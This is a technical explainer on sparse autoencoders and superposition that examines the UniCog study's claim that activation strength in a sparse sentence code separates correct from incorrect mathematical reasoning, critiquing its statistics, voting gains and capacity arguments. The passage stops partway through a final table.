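# Active dimensions and latent size in sparse codes: when signals of correct and incorrect reasoning stay separable

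## Sparse codes, latent size and separable signals

A sparse code is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, that describes a language model's internal state at one moment or a sentence the model has written. Interpretability researchers build such codes because the few nonzero entries are often easier to understand than the model's own numbers. Some also use them to check reasoning. They collect a model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, add up the entries in each solution's code, and compare the totals for correct and incorrect solutions. Whoever builds the code chooses how long the list is and how many entries may be nonzero at once, and those choices may determine whether a difference shows up in the totals.

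### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, that vector has 896 entries.

A feature is a property of the input that a model might represent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function from texts to numbers, such as whether the text is a question or whether it is about dogs. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.

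A space of 896 dimensions has room for only 896 directions at right angles to one another, and language has far more properties than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they can store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely present. This arrangement, in which the features' directions overlap slightly, is called superposition.

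*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example with three features in two dimensions. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, caused by the overlap between the arrows. They happen to be negative, so a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and recovery is exact.

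If the first feature has the value 3 and the second has the value 2, the activation becomes (2, 1.73), and the readings are 2, 0.5 and −2.5. The ReLU still sets the third to zero, but the first two are too low, and the second is only a quarter of its true value. When all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is (0, 0). This is the same activation as when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Superposition causes little error only when few features occur together.

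### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to unpack activations into a longer vector with few active entries. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write out the usual recipe. An encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix E with d rows, where d is usually much larger than the length of x, and applies a ReLU:

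z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The result z is the latent vector. Its d entries are the latent dimensions, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. A decoder V then rebuilds the activation by adding up d learned directions, one per entry, each multiplied by the value of that entry:

x̂ = Vz + b

Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets b and c to lower the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between x and x̂.

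Nothing described so far makes z properly sparse. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ReLU removes negative values but leaves small positive ones. If the network can use all of them, it can rebuild its input without separating any features. One remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute entries of z, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. The number of active entries then depends on that constant and varies from input to input. The other remedy is the Top-K rule, which keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

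The triangle of arrows can serve as a miniature autoencoder with d = 3 if the arrows are both the encoder's rows and the decoder's directions. For the activation (2, 1.73), z is (2, 0.5, 0) after the ReLU. With K = 2, both positive entries are kept and the squared reconstruction error is 1.75. With K = 1, only the first is kept, the error rises to 3, and the second feature is absent from the code.

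An L1 penalty and the Top-K rule affect the sum of a code's entries differently. With an L1 penalty, one solution can have a higher total than another because more entries are active or because the active ones are larger. The penalty also pulls every positive value towards zero, as Gao and colleagues note. Under the Top-K rule, every input has the same number of active entries (the K largest are nearly always positive at reasonable settings), so totals can differ only because of the sizes of those entries.

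*UniCog* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), the study that linked the size of a code to the separability of correct and incorrect reasoning, used the Top-K rule in a model slightly different from a standard SAE. Its encoder is a small transformer that reads the text of a sentence, and a second transformer has to regenerate the sentence from the sparse code.

### Three counts that are easy to mix up

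The latent size d is the length of the vector, including zeros. The active count K is the number of nonzero entries for one input. When K varies between inputs, researchers report its average, called L0. In the main UniCog setting, d is 14,336 and K is 512, so about 3.6% of the entries are active for each sentence.

Neither d nor K determines how many different entries a whole solution uses. A ten-sentence solution in that code uses at least 512, if every sentence activates the same entries, and at most 5,120, if no two sentences share any. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) reports a similar count for a model's own neurons instead of a sparse code, and finds that correct responses activated fewer different neurons than incorrect ones. That result compares solutions measured in the same way, whereas changing K changes the measurement, so it doesn't show that a smaller K would separate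 correct from incorrect solutions better.

The latent size d can overstate how many entries are in use, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of entries died this way when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million entries. Doubling d can therefore add few entries that ever activate. The latent size is also not a count of the model's features, since several entries may cover one feature, as Shi and colleagues also point out.

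### From a vector to one score

To compare solutions, researchers have to reduce each one to a single number. Liu and colleagues use the mean absolute value of its d entries. Within one code, the mean ranks solutions in the same order as the sum of absolute values, because it divides every sum by the same d.

When a code describes single tokens or sentences, a further step has to combine them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests four ways of doing this over tokens: the mean, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted sum. Suppose nine sentences of a solution score 1 and one faulty sentence scores 6. The mean is 1.5, close to the 1 that a solution without faults would score, while the maximum is 6. But if an unusual formula gives a sentence in a correct solution a score of 6, the maximum no longer separates the two solutions. *Measuring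 Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off for tokens. The best choice there depended on the task, with the last token working best for text on environmental topics and the maximum for social and governance topics.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), replacing the last token with the maximum lowered the score in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10 AUC (explained below) for truthfulness. A change in aggregation can therefore look like a change in the quality of the signal. The result doesn't show that the maximum is a poor choice in general, because the directions were estimated at the last token.

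A plain sum gives every entry equal weight, whereas a probe is a small classifier that learns a separate weight for each entry from labelled examples. For example, the linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the results over tokens.

If a probe separates correct from incorrect solutions but a plain sum of the same code entries does not, the code contains the signal and summing loses it. If both fail, the signal may be missing from the code, but a failed linear probe doesn't prove that. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features are stored in one dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but no linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either. A successful probe shows that the information is in the code, but not whether the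 model uses it.

### Measuring separability

In a hypothetical set of six solutions, the three correct ones have summed activations of 10, 12 and 14, and the three incorrect ones have 13, 15 and 17. Liu and colleagues report that errors are associated with higher activation, so the solution with the lowest total ranks first.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. The correct solution ranks higher in eight of the nine pairs here; in the other, the incorrect solution at 13 ranks above the correct one at 14. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

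The other measure, d-prime, is the gap between the two means divided by the groups' shared standard deviation. (It is unrelated to the latent size d.) The means are 12 and 15 and the standard deviation is 2 in each group, so d-prime is 1.5. When both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, the two measures are related by AUC = Φ(d-prime/√2), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. A d-prime of 1.5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.86, close to the 0.89 counted from only six cases.

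Two kinds of damage can then lead to the same result:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Gap | Standard deviation | d-prime | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10, 12, 14 | 13, 15, 17 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Spread doubled | 8, 12, 16 | 11, 15, 19 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gap halved | 10, 12, 14 | 11.5, 13.5, 15.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the second row, unrelated variation obscures the difference, while in the third the difference itself has shrunk. AUC and d-prime do not distinguish these cases, so an explanation of why separability fell needs to report the gap and the spread separately. Dividing every total by the same constant changes neither measure, so averaging over a longer vector does not by itself reduce separability. If a larger d reduces separability, the cause must be what the additional entries contain.

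Separability also differs from accuracy. Self-consistency, the usual way to use several sampled answers, takes the most frequent one. If the three correct solutions above all give 42 and the incorrect ones give 40, 44 and 48, 42 wins without any activation score. If the three incorrect solutions all give 40, the vote is tied and the score can decide it. A score with a high AUC may therefore add almost nothing to accuracy on questions where the vote is already right, but it may matter a good deal where the vote is close.

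### The claim, and what could support it

Signals of correct and incorrect reasoning are easiest to separate at intermediate values of K, the number of active dimensions, and d, the latent size. Small codes mix the signal with other information, and large codes spread it over so many entries that it weakens when they are added up.

That restates the suggestion in *UniCog* in terms of separability. When Liu and colleagues varied K and d, they measured the accuracy of final answers after a vote weighted by activation, not separability itself. Crowding and scattering are their explanation for the pattern, and that explanation could be wrong even if the pattern is real.

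Garg and colleagues prove that if k features are present at once and a linear probe must be able to read each of them, the number of neurons needed grows almost with the square of k. With unrestricted decoding, it grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. This makes crowding a plausible explanation, but the theorem is about recovering every feature, not separating two groups by a sum. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains a simplified model in which activations consist of one stable component plus variation spread thinly over many directions. Keeping only the largest entries suppresses much of that variation. If correctness lies in the variation, a small K discards it even without crowding.

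Feature-recovery experiments examine the code directly. With artificial data, researchers know the true features and can check whether one entry has merged several of them, but with real models they have to guess which features should be there. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The score of the best single entry rose and then fell as the active count grew, while a larger d generally helped. The claimed rise and fall therefore appears for the active count but mostly not for d. However, the tasks covered subjects such as sentiment and language identification, and scoring the single best entry differs greatly from summing over all entries.

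Training the same system at many values of K or d tests the shape most directly. These sweeps need a range wide enough to include the peak, and repeated training runs, since otherwise a bump may be due to chance. Alone, they provide little evidence about the cause, because changing K also changes the reconstruction error and the number of dead entries. Counting active units in correct and incorrect solutions helps test the narrower claim that errors come with broader or stronger activity under a fixed code.

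Checks for confounds logically come before all of this, though people usually do them later. Incorrect solutions tend to be longer and to come from harder problems. If summed activation tracks length or difficulty, a peak at intermediate K and d would show which codes best measure those properties and would have little to do with correctness.

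## The UniCog experiment

Liu and colleagues built UniCog to study what they call the cognitive abilities of language models. They cover their test of different values of K and d in only two paragraphs and a few charts near the end of the paper. The meaning of a peak in those charts depends on what activation strength measures in UniCog and how much a change in activation can affect a vote.

### From a sentence to a code and back

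UniCog's encoder and decoder are both versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. A final layer with a ReLU expands the encoder's output from 896 entries to 14,336, or 16 times as many, and the Top-K rule then keeps 512 of them. The decoder receives the code as a prefix and generates the sentence token by token. Liu and colleagues trained the pair on NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which they cut into sentences.

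The training objective has two terms. One rewards the decoder for giving the original sentence a high probability. The other is a penalty for codes that lie far from zero, measured against a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = 0.01. If the encoder's own noise has the same width, as the shared symbol σ in the paper suggests, the penalty works out as

(sum of squared entries) / (2σ²) = 5,000 × (sum of squared entries)

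An entry of 0.01 then adds a penalty of 0.5, and an entry of 0.02 adds a penalty of 2. The larger entry is justified only if it makes the sentence at least e², or about 7.4, times as probable. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this, but it matters for everything they report about activation strength. A code trained this way should have large entries where the decoder needs a lot of information to reconstruct the sentence, which may be the case for long or unusual sentences whether or not they are correct.

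The encoder also receives little information about whether a step is correct. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the input is a single sentence, without the problem or the earlier steps. A reader can see the error in "So 12 × 3 = 46" from the sentence alone, but "so 5 apples are left" is wrong only in relation to a particular problem. If the code for the second sentence carries a signal of error, the signal must come from the wording.

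The encoder works from text and has no access to the internal state of the model that wrote the solution, so UniCog can handle closed models such as GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues defend this approach by showing that the small decoder imitates the larger models well. Its average perplexity on their solutions (roughly, the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step) stays below 2. They also compared its token probabilities with those of Qwen3-8B, a model 16 times larger, and found a KL divergence of 1.61 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1.57 on MATH-500 (500 high-school problems).

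They call this divergence quite low, which is hard to accept. In the usual units, 1.6 means the two models' probabilities for a token differ by a factor of about five on average. A perplexity below 2 also means a loss below 0.69 per token, and a KL divergence in the usual direction would not normally exceed that loss. They therefore probably computed the two figures under different conditions.

Even perfect imitation would only show that the decoder can produce the same text. Liu and colleagues write that they "do not distinguish between the activations and their resultant output sentences", but the distinction affects what they can conclude. They call the code a latent mind, and when they report strong activation in GPT-4o's latent mind, they have measured it in a half-billion-parameter model that was given GPT-4o's text.

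### Stronger activation in wrong solutions

Liu and colleagues collected solutions from six models to compare correct and incorrect reasoning: DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. The problems came from CogMath, a benchmark with nine variants of each root problem, made for instance by paraphrasing it, removing a necessary condition or asking for backward reasoning. Eight of the nine variants have reference answers, so Liu and colleagues could mark solutions to those as correct or incorrect.

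Averaged over the whole code, activation was 1.1 to 2.0 times as strong in wrong solutions as in correct ones. The UniCog paper gives the same range for the comparison between the harder variants and the root problems. Activation was strongest when a necessary condition was missing, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of the task.

That complicates the first result, because even activation that tracked only difficulty would be stronger in wrong solutions in a comparison across many problems. Strong activation is also not a general sign of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the strongest activation of the six models and was also the most accurate of the four that Liu and colleagues later tested on other benchmarks. The score is most likely to be useful for comparing several solutions by one model to the same problem, which is how they later use it.

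Entries 3576, 11211 and 12000 stood out. When active, they were more than twice as strong in wrong solutions as in correct ones across nearly all the variants, but they were active 40% to 80% less often. These two differences have opposite effects on the total. Suppose an entry has strength 1 in correct solutions and activates in half of their sentences, so that it adds 0.5 per sentence on average. If it has strength 2 in wrong solutions but activates 60% less often, it adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. With an 80% drop in frequency, the strength would have to rise fivefold to keep the entry's average contribution the same. So these entries may do little to explain why wrong solutions have higher totals, and a sum could hide any information they carry about correctness.

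Liu and colleagues picked the three entries out of 14,336 after looking at the results, considering only those active in more than 10% of wrong cases. With so many candidates, a few would stand out by chance in any one comparison. Their consistency across variants makes chance less likely, though the variants all derive from the same root problems. The entries' index numbers apply only to this encoder, since a new training run could assign them differently.

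Liu and colleagues checked whether wrong solutions have stronger activation merely because they are longer. They sorted solutions into bands 100 tokens wide and compared wrong with correct solutions inside each band. Wrong solutions had stronger activation in every band, and the ratio did not rise systematically with length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. But the bands hold only the total number of tokens roughly constant. Since each code describes one sentence, a solution with fewer, longer sentences could still have stronger activation than another of the same length. Solutions in a band can also come from different problems, so the comparison doesn't control for difficulty.

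Liu and colleagues suggest that faulty reasoning brings in noise or redundant signals, and cite an earlier study by an overlapping group, *Verifying Large Language Models' Reasoning Paths via Correlation Matrix Rank* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). That study took the dot product of every problem token's vector with every solution token's vector and arranged the results in a matrix. The matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, tended to be higher for wrong solutions and distinguished them from correct ones with over 75% accuracy. The study's mathematical argument derives the higher rank by assuming that a wrong solution contains unrelated noise from the point where it goes wrong. The experiment is evidence that wrong and correct solutions differ, but the noise is assumed, and UniCog does not measure it separately.

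Any two problem variants shared 82% to 97% of their active entries, compared with 3.6% expected for two random sets of K = 512 entries. The overlap between CogMath solutions and WikiText-103, a collection of general English text, was 53.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that all six models have a shared core of reasoning with small additions for particular abilities. But a single encoder produced every code, so similar codes for different models may only mean that the models write mathematics in similar ways.

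The overlap stayed stable as K changed from 128 to 1,024. If small codes had room only for the shared core, the overlap should have risen towards 100% at K = 128. Instead, about 4 to 23 of the 128 entries (3% to 18%) still differed. This is weak evidence against crowding, but it comes from comparing types of problem, and the difference between correct and incorrect solutions could behave differently.

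### Turning activation into votes

For each problem, Liu and colleagues sample N solutions from a model and give each a score A, the mean absolute value of the entries in its code. They don't explain how they combine the codes of a solution's sentences into the single code used for this score. Averaging the sentence codes would treat long solutions very differently from summing them.

The solutions then receive ranks from 1, for the strongest activation, to N, for the weakest. A solution with rank r gets a vote of weight 1 + 0.5(r − 1), and the answer with the largest total weight wins. In a made-up case with five solutions, the votes could fall like this:

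| Solution | Score A | Rank r | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.011 | 5 | 3.0 | 42 |
| Second | 0.012 | 4 | 2.5 | 42 |
| Third | 0.014 | 3 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Fourth | 0.015 | 2 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Fifth | 0.019 | 1 | 1.0 | 40 |

Self-consistency would choose 40 by three votes to two, but weighted voting would choose 42 by 5.5 to 4.5. If the second and third solutions swapped scores, the two answers would tie at 5.

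Only the order of the scores can affect the result. If the fifth solution's score were 0.19 instead of 0.019, the result would be the same. Often even the order makes no difference. When four of the five solutions agree, their combined weight is at least 7, and the remaining solution's weight is at most 3. When the split is three to two, the minority wins outright only if it has the two weakest activations. If the order were random, this would happen one time in ten, and a tie would also happen one time in ten.

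Voting accuracy is therefore a blunt measure of separability: even a score with no signal at all would leave most votes as they were.

Liu and colleagues justify the weights by saying correct solutions rely on "fewer and more targeted latent dimensions". Under the Top-K rule, that cannot be true of single sentences. A correct solution could still use fewer different entries across all its sentences, but the score A, as they define it, measures strength and does not count entries.

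They also leave out the value of N in the main experiments, which affects how strongly activation counts. The heaviest vote weighs 3 times as much as the lightest with five solutions, and 8.5 times as much with 16. The single-answer scores on AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, are all multiples of 1/150, which would fit five samples per problem.

### How much the ranking adds

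The headline improvement of up to 7.5 percentage points is for GPT-4o and compares the weighted vote with a single answer. Plain voting (self-consistency) already accounts for a good part of that gain, so it is the fairer comparison for a method that ranks sampled answers. The first three columns below show average accuracies over four benchmarks, and the last four show the differences between activation-weighted voting and self-consistency on each benchmark.

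| Model | Single answer | Self-consistency | Activation-weighted | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 96.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.2 | 53.5 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +5.4 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.9 | 61.8 | +3.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 39.4 | 41.0 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +3.3 | 0.0 |

The average gains over self-consistency are 0.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.3 for GPT-4o, 0.9 for Qwen3-8B and 1.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each benchmark has equal weight, so the 30 problems from one AIME year count as much as the 500 in MATH-500. A single AIME problem changes the score on its own benchmark by 3.3 points and the average by 0.8.

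One AIME problem accounts for nearly all of DeepSeek-V3.2's gain and about half of LLaMA's. GPT-4o improved the most by far, and almost 90% of its gain comes from the two AIME sets. On AIME 2025, it went from solving three problems to solving six. If the weighted vote gained three problems and lost none, there would be a one in eight chance of that happening even if gains and losses were equally likely. On MATH-500, where one problem is worth 0.2 points, the weighted vote solved seven more problems for GPT-4o and nine more for LLaMA, but one fewer for each of the other two models.

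Qwen3-8B's gain comes entirely from GSM8K, where self-consistency scored 92.5 and the weighted vote 96.2. Ranking solutions by length scored 95.8 there, by perplexity 95.9, and by the correlation-matrix rank from the 2025 study 96.0, so most of the gain does not depend on the sparse code.

The comparison with ranking by length also gives weaker support than Liu and colleagues suggest for the claim that activation does not merely reflect length. Their method beat a ranking that gives more weight to longer solutions. But if wrong solutions tend to be longer, the competing explanation is that weak activation picks out short solutions, and testing it requires a ranking that gives more weight to shorter ones, which they do not report. The length ranking they used still beat self-consistency by 1.4 points on average for GPT-4o.

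Liu and colleagues also tried reducing the code to one number by taking the largest entry, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the sum over active entries only. All performed about as well as the mean. Because inactive entries are zero, the sum over active entries ranks solutions exactly as the mean does, unless they divided it by a number of active entries that differs between solutions.

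The similar results for the largest entry and the L2 norm are somewhat informative. Liu and colleagues interpret them as evidence that correct and incorrect solutions are so far apart in activation that the choice of score hardly matters. The voting step could equally explain them, because two scores can rank the solutions quite differently and still select the same answer. The result for the largest entry is also relevant to the idea that large codes scatter the signal, because taking a maximum doesn't sum the entries.

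### Varying K and d

Liu and colleagues tested four values of K (128, 256, 512 and 1,024) and three values of d (8, 16 and 32 times 896, or 7,168, 14,336 and 28,672), apparently changing one while keeping the other at its default. They report that accuracy falls when either is too small or too large. The results appear only in charts, with MATH in the main text and GSM8K, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 in an appendix, so readers can only estimate the peak accuracy.

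UniCog's other results limit how much accuracy a badly chosen code could lose. If the code lost the signal completely, the solutions would be ranked at random, and accuracy would fall to roughly the level of self-consistency. On MATH-500, the default code is only 1.8 points above that level for LLaMA and 1.4 for GPT-4o. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B it is slightly below, so there is no gain to lose. A fall well below self-consistency would need another cause, such as a score that ranks wrong solutions above correct ones, which neither crowding nor scattering predicts.

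Three values of d are also very few for finding a peak. If d made no difference, the middle value would still score highest one time in three by chance. For K, one of the two middle values would score highest half the time. A similar shape on four benchmarks would be better evidence than on one, but two of the four are AIME sets, where accuracy moves in steps of 3.3 points. All four also depend on the same trained encoders, so if the encoder for d = 28,672 happened to train badly, it could lower the results on every benchmark. Liu and colleagues don't mention repeating any training run.

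It is also unclear how they chose the default of K = 512 and d = 14,336. If they chose it because it scored best on these benchmarks, the other settings were bound to score worse, and part of the difference would be due to chance and would not recur on new problems.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall at the two ends to crowding and scattering. They write that in a small code the signals "may be overwhelmed by other information". The "may" is appropriate, because no experiment in the paper tests either explanation. Liu and colleagues do not report AUC, d-prime, or the gap and spread of the scores at each setting, though they could have computed any of these from the solutions they already had. The crowding explanation concerns how cleanly a code separates different kinds of information. Liu and colleagues say they could not apply the standard measures of this, because the measures need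 labels for the abilities behind each reasoning step and no such data exist for complex mathematics.

Some of the settings are hard to fit to the explanation. A code with K = 1,024 and d = 14,336 has 7.1% of its entries active, and so does one with K = 512 and d = 7,168, yet Liu and colleagues would attribute a fall in accuracy to scattering in the first and to crowding in the second. Both could be happening, because the first code has twice as many active entries, but separating the effect of the number of active entries from that of their share would require a full grid of K and d. The smallest code also may not be short of room, since the choice of which 128 of 14,336 entries to activate can already convey about 1,050 bits.

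Each setting also requires training a new encoder and decoder, and a larger code may need more training to reach the same quality. Liu and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error or the number of dead entries for the different settings. The multiples of 896 suggest that the decoder receives the code as 8, 16 or 32 prefix vectors, each as wide as the model. In that case, changing d would also change the number of vectors the decoder receives, which could raise or lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to crowding or scattering.

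Liu and colleagues posted the UniCog paper on 25 January 2026, and it seems to have had no revision or independent replication since. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with UniCog and cites it for the idea of weighted voting. Its weights come from a probe trained on correctness labels rather than from activation strength.

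## Theory of how much a sparse code can hold

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy at small K and small d to crowding. This explanation holds only if the code runs short of room, which can be partly checked because the capacity of a sparse code is easy to calculate.

### Counting the active sets

A Top-K code can vary in which entries are active and in how large they are. Ignoring the sizes, there are d options for the first active entry, d − 1 for the second, and so on for K entries. This counts every set K! times, once for each order, so the number of different active sets is

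C(d, K) = d! / (K! × (d − K)!)

With d = 4 and K = 2, there are 6 sets. The base-2 logarithm turns the count into bits, and log₂ 6 is about 2.6. UniCog's settings give much larger numbers:

| K | d | Share of entries active | Choice of active set, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 14,336 | 0.9% | 1,050 |
| 256 | 14,336 | 1.8% | 1,850 |
| 512 | 14,336 | 3.6% | 3,180 |
| 1,024 | 14,336 | 7.1% | 5,320 |
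| 512 | 7,168 | 7.1% | 2,660 |
| 512 | 28,672 | 1.8% | 3,700 |

Doubling d doubles the number of possible positions for each active entry, which adds about one bit for each, or roughly 520 bits at K = 512. Doubling K from 512 to 1,024 adds more than 2,100 bits. The smallest d that Liu and colleagues tried therefore reduces the code's capacity by only a sixth, while the smallest K reduces it by two thirds. If limited capacity caused the fall in accuracy, halving K should reduce accuracy much more than halving d.

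However, more bits are not always better, because a code can lose most of its possible active sets without losing accuracy if the lost ones were of little use. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many bits it takes to describe an activation, where fewer is better. Its codes switch entries on in blocks, so one label identifies several entries. In a code of UniCog's default size, blocks of four would reduce the choice of active set from 3,180 bits to about 790, with 512 entries still active. On activations from an image model, block codes needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE for the same reconstruction error, and blocks of two to four entries needed the fewest.

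### What one sentence needs

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries at most 17 bits. (Qwen's vocabulary is slightly larger.) At that rate, the 1,050 bits at K = 128 can specify any sequence of about 61 tokens, including gibberish.

Real sentences are far more predictable. In 1951, Claude Shannon used guessing experiments to estimate that written English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader knows the previous 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports results within those bounds from modern language models, and a count of four to five characters per token. Even at 1.3 bits per character, a sentence of 30 tokens contains under 190 bits. UniCog encodes each sentence without its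 context, which makes the opening words harder to predict, but doubling the figure to allow for this would still leave most of the 1,050 bits unused. Mathematical notation may be less predictable than English prose, in which case the limit of 17 bits per token is safer to use.

Noise reduces what the code can carry in practice. UniCog's training penalises large entries, and each unit of penalty allows the code to carry at most 1.44 bits on average. With the encoder noise width of 0.01 assumed earlier, 128 entries of size 0.01 can carry at most 92 bits, which is too few for many sentences. But 128 entries of size 0.02 can carry up to 369 bits, the same as 512 entries of size 0.01. A smaller K therefore doesn't lower this limit as long as training can enlarge the remaining entries enough to compensate.

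Yang and colleagues estimated the capacity of their step-level autoencoder in a similar way. They held the sum of the code's absolute entries near 10 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If each active entry takes up four standard deviations of noise, or 0.04, a sum of 10 allows 250 of the 896 entries to be active. Choosing which 250 conveys about 760 bits. (Their printed formula reverses the two numbers, which would make the answer zero.) The figure of 250 is an estimate of what the sum allows, not a count of active entries. Ten entries of size 1 would give the same sum, but choosing ten from 896 conveys only 76 bits, plus whatever their sizes add. Their decoder also receives the problem and the previous steps, so its code needs to carry less information than UniCog's.

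The bottleneck could instead be UniCog's decoder. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a frozen language model can recover from a single input vector. For each text, they adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model predicted the text correctly, and measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. The vector held about 430 bits for Pythia-410M, which is close in size to UniCog's decoder. For Llama-3.2-1B it held about 2,120 bits, or 6% of the 32,768 bits in its 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and UniCog's decoder probably receives at least eight.

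These measurements slightly overstate capacity, because Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as recovered if 99% of its tokens were correct, and they gave the model the true preceding tokens at every step. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) required the model to regenerate the whole text perfectly on its own, and the longest recoverable texts were only a little shorter.

So counting capacity alone can't explain why accuracy would fall at K = 128, let alone at d = 7,168. But a small code with plenty of capacity could still lose information if the trained encoder uses that capacity badly. Kuratov and colleagues note that encoders typically compress text without loss by at most a factor of about 10, while vectors fitted to one text at a time reached about 1,500.

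### The same 896 numbers

UniCog's encoder computes all d entries from the same 896 numbers, so if those numbers are fixed, a larger d adds no information about the sentence. If a correct and an incorrect sentence produce the same 896 numbers, they also produce the same code, whether it has 7,168 entries or 28,672. Training at a different d could change the 896 numbers, but that change would come from training, not from the extra entries.

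A longer code can still make existing information easier to use, for instance by giving one entry to a combination of properties that a shorter code spreads over three. It also lowers reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of SAEs on GPT-4 as a function of K and d. At K = 128 and d = 131,072, their formula implies that doubling d lowers the error by about 7% and doubling K lowers it by about 10%. Doubling d raises the number of bits in the choice of active set by 9%, whereas doubling K raises it by 83%. Reconstruction error therefore doesn't follow the bit count, which is another reason not to rely much on the count.

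### What can still go wrong at small K

Training is one possible explanation, because each sentence trains only the entries it activates. With UniCog's batches of 256 sentences, an average entry is active 9.1 times per batch at K = 512 but only 2.3 times at K = 128. Different types of problem activate mostly the same entries, so many others may almost never be trained. Decoding may also be harder at K = 128. If the decoder receives the code as 16 vectors of 896 numbers, each vector has only eight nonzero numbers on average.

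Overlapping features are also difficult to describe with a linear dictionary, in which each entry contributes one fixed direction. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features of strength 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 in a two-dimensional space. The first feature has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second dimension. The activation is (0.5, 0.2) because the third feature cancels 0.8 of the second, and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). A Top-K rule with K = 1 keeps the first feature, although the second was twice as strong. With K = 2, the rule also keeps the second feature, but at a fifth of its true strength.

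Cui and colleagues prove that standard SAEs recover the true features in general only when those features are extremely rare, so that hardly any two occur together. This limits how much a larger K can help, since it cannot restore what has already cancelled out in the activation. The proof covers SAEs with a linear decoder, so it applies only loosely to UniCog, whose transformer decoder can decode entries in combination.

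Then there is the competition for places. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse a simplified case in which all features have equal strength and point in directions at right angles. For codes that use a separate entry for each feature, they derive

reconstruction error + average number of active entries = average number of features present

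Giving a feature its own entry therefore lowers the error by exactly the share of inputs in which the feature occurs. If 40% of sentences mention fractions and 2% contain an arithmetic slip, an entry for fractions lowers the error by 0.40 and an entry for slips lowers it by 0.02. The loss does not account for the fact that the entry for slips would be more useful for judging solutions.

Mencattini and colleagues also prove that when features often occur together and K is small, an SAE can lower its error by merging them into one entry. A small invented case shows what this can do to a sum. Suppose 40% of sentences mention fractions without an error, 15% mention fractions and contain an error, 5% contain only an error, and 40% have neither. All features have strength 1. The score is the sum of the entries, and a higher score counts as a sign of an error:

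| Code with d = 2 | Reconstruction error | AUC of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| K = 2, one entry for fractions and one for errors | 0 | 0.94 |
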